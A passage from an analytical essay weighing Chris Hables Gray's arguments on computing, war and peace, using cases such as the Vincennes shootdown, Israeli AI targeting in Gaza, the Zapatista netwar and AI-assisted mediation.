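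Lawson is less pessimistic than Gray in thinking that a powerful country can still affect which outcomes are likely. He compares knowledge of the likely outcomes to a hurricane forecast, where the possible paths spread out with distance but stay within a cone.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised system that tracked aircraft by radar and directed its weapons. Gray considers Aegis the most sophisticated computerised weapon system anyone had used in combat, and calls the disaster "a perfect case" of why computers must be judged together with the people and institutions around them.

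Gray gives several reasons why the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner. A five-inch gun had jammed, the automated Phalanx guns for close defence were unreliable, and the ship's Standard missiles needed miles to accelerate. The captain could not trust his defences at short range, so he fired early. The displays in the combat information centre were badly designed. The crew had trained only for fleet battles against the Soviets and saw the attack they expected, an error known as scenario fulfilment. The Navy's own investigation found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crewmen reported it descending. Other American ships identified the flight correctly, but the *Vincennes* was in charge because it had the best computer system. Gray also blames American support for Iraq in its war with Iran and the ship's mission against small Iranian patrol boats, a mission Gray calls illegal.

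James Nugent, replying on the same website, argues that the faults in the guns had nothing to do with the decision. A ship defends itself in layers and engages an aircraft as far away as it can, so the *Vincennes* would have used its Standard missiles first even if everything else had worked. Phalanx has a range of about a mile and is a last resort, since the wreckage of an aircraft destroyed that close could still hit the ship. Nugent adds that Gray himself had written in an earlier paper that the jammed gun did not contribute.

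Nugent also defends the mission. Iranian boats had fired on the ship's helicopter, and the Navy was in the Gulf to escort Kuwaiti tankers through waters Iran had mined. Above all, he insists that Aegis was never in automatic mode; the captain authorised the two missiles.

Nugent is right about the guns, and Gray's case is better without them. But Nugent also agrees with Gray that the displays were poor, that nobody had trained the crew for such a situation, and that its expectations misled it. The displays were part of Aegis, so it is odd for Nugent to say that Aegis did exactly what it was supposed to do. Gray's rule that a system which fails through human error "has failed none-the-less" fits the facts that both men accept.

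The case is weaker evidence for Gray's larger claim. Nugent thinks realistic training would very likely have exposed the problem with the displays, and if so, the Navy could have prevented this disaster by ordinary means. The case does support one of Gray's complaints about faith in computers, because according to Gray, the Navy put the ship with the best machine in command, and that ship made the error.

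### AI targeting and victory

The publisher's summary of the 2005 book has two shorter examples. The fighting in Somalia showed that "the highest technology can't win the simplest conflict", and even the best missile defence would have been useless against the box-cutters of 11 September. The second example shows that an enemy can go around an expensive defence, as Hamas did on 7 October 2023, when its fighters broke through a border fence that Israel guarded with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns. The example is still a little unfair, since a missile shield is meant to stop missiles.

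In 1998 Gray wrote that the American military had been trying to apply AI to battle since the 1970s "with no success". The claim was defensible at the time, although American planners had used an AI program called DART to schedule transport for the 1991 Gulf War. It is now out of date. Gray's book on Gaza, *AI, Sacred Violence, and War*, covers Maven, Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, and Israeli targeting systems.

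The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes three of these systems. Lavender searches databases and gives the probability that a person is a legitimate target, Gospel picks out fixed targets such as tunnels, and Where's Daddy? detects when someone is in a certain place. The newspaper reports that Israel routinely accepts only 80 per cent confidence and has profiled as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

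Gospel and Lavender apparently made bombing much faster. According to Anthony King's figures, which Alnajar repeats in a review of King's *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), Gospel raised the number of targets from at most 100 a year to 100 a day, and Lavender raised it to 428 a day. Officers had 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male. Alnajar thinks that at this speed a person only approves the machine's choice.

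The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject that description. According to One Decision's *How Israel's AI warfare is changing the battlefield*, the IDF says that the tools assist people, that people always make the final decision, and that the laws of war still apply. The NZ Herald reports that Israel also uses software to predict how many civilians a strike might harm, which helps it comply with international law. In an AFCEA article, Mimran defends the IDF's record by arguing that the casualties are not that high for the quantity of explosives used, but other analysts disagree.

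Former senior IDF officers told the NZ Herald that an internal audit found some systems misunderstood Arabic slang, and that reports to commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or a machine. That would make meaningful review difficult, whatever the rules are. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* urges caution about all such accounts, because Israeli intelligence is secret and both sides spread false information.

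If the reports are roughly accurate, the systems solved Israel's shortage of targets. In earlier wars, according to RUSI, the air force ran out of targets after a few weeks, and in 2019 the government set up a directorate to produce more. In Gray's view, more targets do not bring victory, because war today is about "winning hearts and minds, not body counts". This restates the claim from *Postmodern War* that wars can only be won politically. The result so far is consistent with that claim, since Hamas was much weaker but still governed part of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of war.

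However, Gaza is not a clean test of AI. In *Gaza and AI*, Gray (2024) blames Israel's conduct on both religious fundamentalism and "an irrational enthusiasm for new military technologies". If the government's aims were unattainable, it would have failed with or without computers. Gray also writes more about policy than about how the machines work. In the *Open Peer Review of article Vol.21 N.2*, a referee who admired Gray's 2024 article on the subject still asked for more detail on how the collected data led to the AI's decisions.

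King reaches a conclusion similar to Gray's by a different argument. He interviewed 126 people in defence, government and the technology industry, and argues that AI helps soldiers fight more than it replaces them. According to pbvinge's reading notes on King's book, also titled *AI, Automation, and War*, King considers the gains in finding and striking targets real. But when both sides can see and hit almost anything that moves, armies struggle to manoeuvre and campaigns slow down. King's explanation of why better targeting fails to produce quick victories therefore doesn't depend on the limits of knowledge.

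The war in Ukraine fits this explanation. Wirtz cites an estimate that drones account for two-thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed there, and that ten $500 drones can stop a $10 million tank. Yet drones have not given either side a quick victory, partly because each keeps adapting to the other. The strategist Colin Gray predicted this in 1996, when he wrote that in war what worked yesterday may fail tomorrow "precisely because it worked yesterday".

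Azerbaijan's success is harder for Gray to explain. After decades of deadlock over Nagorno-Karabakh, it used drones to help defeat Armenian forces in six weeks in 2020, and took the rest of the enclave in 2023. Common Dreams cites the war as proof that the latest technology can be decisive. Drones were not the only cause, since Azerbaijan also had a larger budget and Turkish support. But it won by force and got what it wanted. The abstract of Gray's 2025 book implies this cannot happen, because it says postmodern war "precludes military victories". Gray would do better to say that such victories are rare and depend on a political aim that force can achieve.

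Gray's 1998 prediction that the societies most dependent on information would be the most vulnerable to attacks on it has also held up well. Athanasiadis (2026), in *The AI Struggle for Middle Earth in the U.S.-Israel War on Iran*, reports that Iranian rockets hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on the third day of that war. Gray had been thinking mainly of attacks through cyberspace, but the buildings that house the computers are also vulnerable to physical attack.

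## How computing might serve peace

Gray distrusts military computing but has nothing against computers. According to Routledge's description of *Postmodern War*, Gray did not oppose technological change even in 1997 and found "new hopes for peace" in the coming century. The second half of its sequel, *Peace, War, and Computers*, is about those hopes. In his endorsement, Der Derian credits Gray with "a netcentric course of action for a viable peace", applying to peace a term that resembles the Pentagon's "network-centric warfare".

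Gray makes three arguments for using computing to serve peace. Networks help peace movements organise, art and open debate can weaken the case for war, and computing professionals have a duty to judge weapons by how armed forces actually use them. The arguments are independent, and some have stronger evidence than others.

In *The Crisis of InfoWar*, written for the 1998 Ars Electronica arts festival in Austria, Gray wrote that it had "yet to be proven" that the information revolution favoured peace and democracy, as many activists then believed. Gray argued that the "War Movement", meaning the forces for war, was much stronger than the peace movement and had embraced the new technology "just as ardently", if perhaps more clumsily. Gray was especially scornful of the idea that "a few virtual sit-ins" would make peace inevitable.

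At the same festival, a group of artists called the Electronic Disturbance Theater held a virtual sit-in. Their program, FloodNet, made protesters' browsers repeatedly request pages from the Pentagon's website to slow it down. Pentagon programmers replied with code that filled the protesters' screens with empty windows until they had to restart their computers. The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace's *Information Technology and Peace Activism* (2010) distinguishes using the Internet as a medium of struggle, as FloodNet did, from using it for information and communication. The second use has been more successful, and its best-known example is the campaign that FloodNet's makers supported.

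### Netwar and the Zapatistas

Arquilla and Ronfeldt coined "netwar" in the early 1990s as a companion to "cyberwar". It means conflict, mostly short of conventional war, in which at least one side is a network of scattered groups, often with no central command. In *The Advent of Netwar (Revisited)*, they describe three kinds of network. In a chain, such as a smuggling route, each member deals only with the next. In a hub, everyone goes through one central member. In an all-channel network, everyone can reach everyone else. The all-channel network used to be the hardest to maintain because it needs so much communication, but e-mail and mobile phones made it practical. It has no headquarters for an enemy to attack, so its members depend on shared beliefs to act together.

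Terrorists and drug gangs can organise like this as easily as human-rights campaigners, and Arquilla and Ronfeldt compare netwar to the two-faced god Janus. The publisher's summary of *Peace, War and Computers* gives an example of the harmful side, Marxist guerrillas in Colombia who reported that their computers for tracking kidnappings were ready for the year 2000. Netwar is defined by how groups organise, not by their aims, so its spread does not by itself make peace more likely.

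The Zapatistas also began as an armed group. On 1 January 1994, between one and two thousand insurgents of the Zapatista National Liberation Army occupied five towns and a city in Chiapas, in southern Mexico. They demanded respect for indigenous peoples, real democracy and economic reform. The government increased its troops in the state from 2,000 to about 12,000 and attacked by air and land. Ronfeldt, Arquilla and colleagues (1998), in *The Zapatista Social Netwar in Mexico*, describe how the rebels' spokesman, Subcomandante Marcos, appealed to peaceful activists instead of other guerrillas, and campaigners from the United States, Canada and Europe converged on Mexico, in person and online. They joined Mexican groups in demanding a ceasefire and access to the conflict zone, and they kept the world's press interested in the conflict, which the foreign minister later called "a war of ink".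 On 12 January the president halted combat operations and agreed to negotiate.

Gray's argument depends on this mechanism, in which outsiders who could not defeat an army made it politically damaging for a government to keep using one. But the president also faced other pressures. Mexico's free-trade agreement with the United States and Canada had just come into force, an election was due that August, and the rebels were already retreating into the jungle. The Internet's contribution is even harder to determine. Ronfeldt and colleagues trace the activists' response to two or three decades of organisational and technological change, which suggests that the activists' contacts mattered at least as much as their computers.

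In 2002 two researchers, Halavais and Garrido, tried to measure the network. According to University at Buffalo's *Mexico's Zapatista Guerillas Helped Activist Groups Form Vast Global Communications Network* (2002), they analysed more than 100,000 web pages on 392 domains, and several million links between them, to test the popular idea that the Zapatistas' supporters had become the model for a worldwide coalition of activist groups. The links are good evidence of who was in touch with whom, but not of why a president had made a decision eight years earlier.

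The network did not bring a settlement either. Talks stalled in 1996, the army confined the rebels to a small zone, and many activists moved on to other causes. In December 1997, pro-government paramilitaries murdered 45 people in the village of Acteal. The campaign had probably shortened the open fighting, which is an achievement, but it could not protect people from less visible violence once attention had faded.

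Governments were also learning about netwar, which clearly illustrates Gray's 1998 warning. The U.S. Army paid for the 1998 study, and both Marcos and the Mexican high command read it. Marcos agreed in 1999 that netwar described his movement, and the Mexican generals said they admired the concept. Jody Williams, a leader of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, had heard that the researchers were developing the concept to help governments control movements like hers.

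Williams's campaign is arguably a better model than the Zapatistas'. It allied activist groups with sympathetic governments, relied heavily on the Internet, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, the year governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But the treaty restricts a weapon, not war, and five neighbours of Russia withdrew from it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared an invasion.

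### Large crowds and weak movements

On the weekend of 15 February 2003, between six and ten million people in about sixty countries marched against the coming invasion of Iraq. Activists had used e-mail and websites to agree on a date and publicize the marches. It was probably the largest coordinated protest up to that time, but the invasion went ahead on 20 March.

The marches had some effect. On 1 March, after big protests in Turkey, where most people opposed the war, the Turkish parliament narrowly failed to approve the passage of American troops. This complicated the invasion but did not prevent it. A contributor to the *Tactical Media Reader* complained that President Chirac of France and his European allies had appropriated the demonstrations to legitimise their own position against the United States.

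Networks made it easier to gather a crowd, but George W. Bush and Tony Blair had legislative majorities for war and did not need the crowd's consent. The marchers also had no agreed next step. Tufekci, in *Twitter and Tear Gas*, recalls how hard it was "not to be hopeful" as cheap communication spread. She also gives the best explanation of what went wrong. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington worked for months to bring people there, and in doing so they built an organisation that could bargain and change tactics. A movement that can fill a square in a week may never build such an organisation, so a government can learn less from the size of a march than it once could.

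The wider record of civil resistance fits her account. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studies campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, reported in 2020 that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent since 2010. They had also become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Chenoweth partly blames digital organising, though governments had also become better at repression. Armed campaigns succeeded even less often, so the figures don't show that violence works better. The figures also don't cover campaigns to stop wars, which may be harder to win because a government at war can call its critics disloyal.

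Gray was more hopeful about networks in 2014 than in 1998. In *Social Media in Conflict*, Gray and Gordo López (2014) argue that social media suit movements without leaders, such as the secular Egyptian revolutionaries and the Spanish Indignados, because these movements already work like networks. Armies are hierarchies, so they use social media to watch and control populations, recruit, and publicize themselves, but can't make social media part of how they make decisions.

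The contrast is sensible, but it does not show which side will win. In July 2013, the year before the article appeared, the Egyptian army took power and began crushing the movement that Gray and Gordo López admired. Armed groups have also proved more adaptable than the article suggests. Dafoe and Lyall (2015), in *From cell phones to conflict?*, mention Syrian rebels who corrected their mortar fire with Google Maps and Taliban who sent propaganda by text message. In Ukraine, civilians have reported Russian positions to the army through a phone app. Kidd (2016), in *Social Media and Social Movements*, sorts the research on digital activism into optimistic, pessimistic and ambivalent approaches, and the ambivalent approach looks right on the question of war.

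### Art, debate and citizenship

Gray's case for art starts from the difference between data and knowledge. In the 1998 essay, Gray argues that some knowledge "can only be articulated in art works". Strategists discuss war in abstractions, but Gray sees its basis as what it does to bodies. An artist can make people feel this when a casualty figure does not. Gray also makes a political argument for multiculturalism, by which they mean the view that no single culture or belief system contains the whole truth. People who accept this are less likely to think that God or history requires them to destroy somebody else. If enough citizens changed their minds in these ways, governments would find it harder to recruit soldiers and win votes for war.

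American artists tried something like this during the Vietnam War. In *Kill for Peace*, the art historian Matthew Israel (2013) finds that individual artists and collectives played a significant role in the protests. One group printed a poster with a photograph of villagers massacred at My Lai and the words "And babies," taken from an interview with a soldier who had been there. But a newspaper had already published the My Lai photographs, and American troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973, so the effect of the art is difficult to separate from that of the news and the casualties.

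Most political art reaches few people. e-flux's *Take the Money and Run?* describes such work as "at best a niche production" whose subtler criticisms only educated viewers will notice. The Internet has partly solved this problem. In May 2024 tens of millions of people shared "All Eyes on Rafah", an AI-generated image of tents in Gaza. Digital Media Research Centre's *Post-event* presents it as an example of digital resistance. Israel's offensive in Rafah continued anyway, and few of the people who had seen the image had any influence over the Israeli government.

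Open debate can also strengthen the case for war. *Legitimating War and Retaliation in #IsraelUnderFire and #PrayForIsrael* examines two popular hashtags that people used after 7 October 2023 to justify the war in Gaza, partly on religious grounds. Gray's multiculturalism is a weak answer to them, because someone who believes scripture has settled the matter will reject its premise. In *The Beautification of War*, Keane raises the further problem that governments, soldiers, journalists and citizens now all put out their own pictures of war, and that much of the public is indifferent to them.

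Debate and protest need legal protection, so citizenship is part of the argument. In *Cyborg Citizen* (2001), Gray proposed a "Cyborg Bill of Rights" that included electronic speech and electronic privacy. Such rights would make it harder for a government to spy on or silence an anti-war movement, but they would not guarantee the movement majority support. About 70 per cent of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, even though they had strong rights of free speech.

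### What computing professionals owe

Gray's most practical argument, in *War and Information Technology*, is that the people who build the machines should never judge a technology outside its context of use. They should also judge a system together with its operators, as Gray did with the *Vincennes*. It makes no sense, for instance, to call smart missiles better than B-52 bombers because they are more accurate. An engineer also has to ask what doctrine the missile serves, whether its supposed precision tempts commanders to misuse it, and what the war is for.

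Professionals who follow these rules could make war less likely by refusing to do the work, or by telling the public that a weapon will not perform as promised, which might discourage a government that was counting on it. David Parnas, a software engineer, did both in 1985. He resigned from a panel advising the Star Wars missile-defence programme and explained that nobody could trust its software without being able to test it under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility made similar arguments. The programme continued for years, but its supporters had to answer critics who understood computers.

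In one of the better criticisms of Gray's work, a reply about the *Vincennes*, James Nugent argues that a critic must fully understand how a weapon is used and that Gray never tried to. This is a serious difficulty for the first rule, since much of the relevant doctrine is secret. Insiders are better placed to apply the rule. Gray mentions evidence that someone faked tests on circuit cards for the ship's Phalanx guns. The guns did not cause the disaster, but faked tests are the kind of thing an honest engineer could report.

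The rules are also hard to reconcile with the idea of TerrorWar. If all war is terrorism, no context could justify a weapon, and there is little point in studying the context. But if context matters, an engineer may reasonably conclude that an air-defence system protecting Kyiv is worth building. I think the rules are more useful than the idea of TerrorWar, but they will not lead every conscientious engineer to pacifism.

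A more obvious weakness of refusal is that someone else can take the job. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* (2018) cites the protest as proof that professionals can take a stand. Yet other companies took over the work, and Maven grew. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) recommends acting through institutions instead, with "civil clauses" that commit a university or laboratory to peaceful research. This is fairer to individual scientists, who depend on their employers for money and jobs, but one institution's clause does not bind the others.

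A company has more bargaining power than an employee. Interviewed in *How AI is changing both peace and war* (Conley, 2026), the lawyer Matthew Henshon describes how Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its AI, including by requiring human involvement. Officials objected to taking direction from a contractor. Henshon points out that the military had already built the technology into systems it was using and would struggle to remove it quickly. That gives a supplier some leverage, at least until the military finds a replacement.

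### Computers as mediators

Computers might also help enemies reach an agreement, as the map at the Bosnian peace talks did. The most careful test of AI in this role was with people who were not at war. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2024 on a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher of public debate. Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

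The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were not professionals, and the participants were arguing about public policy with strangers, not with people they had fought in an armed conflict.

Negotiators in a war often understand each other's position well but can't agree because neither side trusts the other to keep its word. A better-drafted statement does not create that trust. The Bosnian talks had their map, but the three presidents came to Ohio after a NATO bombing campaign, and NATO sent about 60,000 troops to enforce the agreement.
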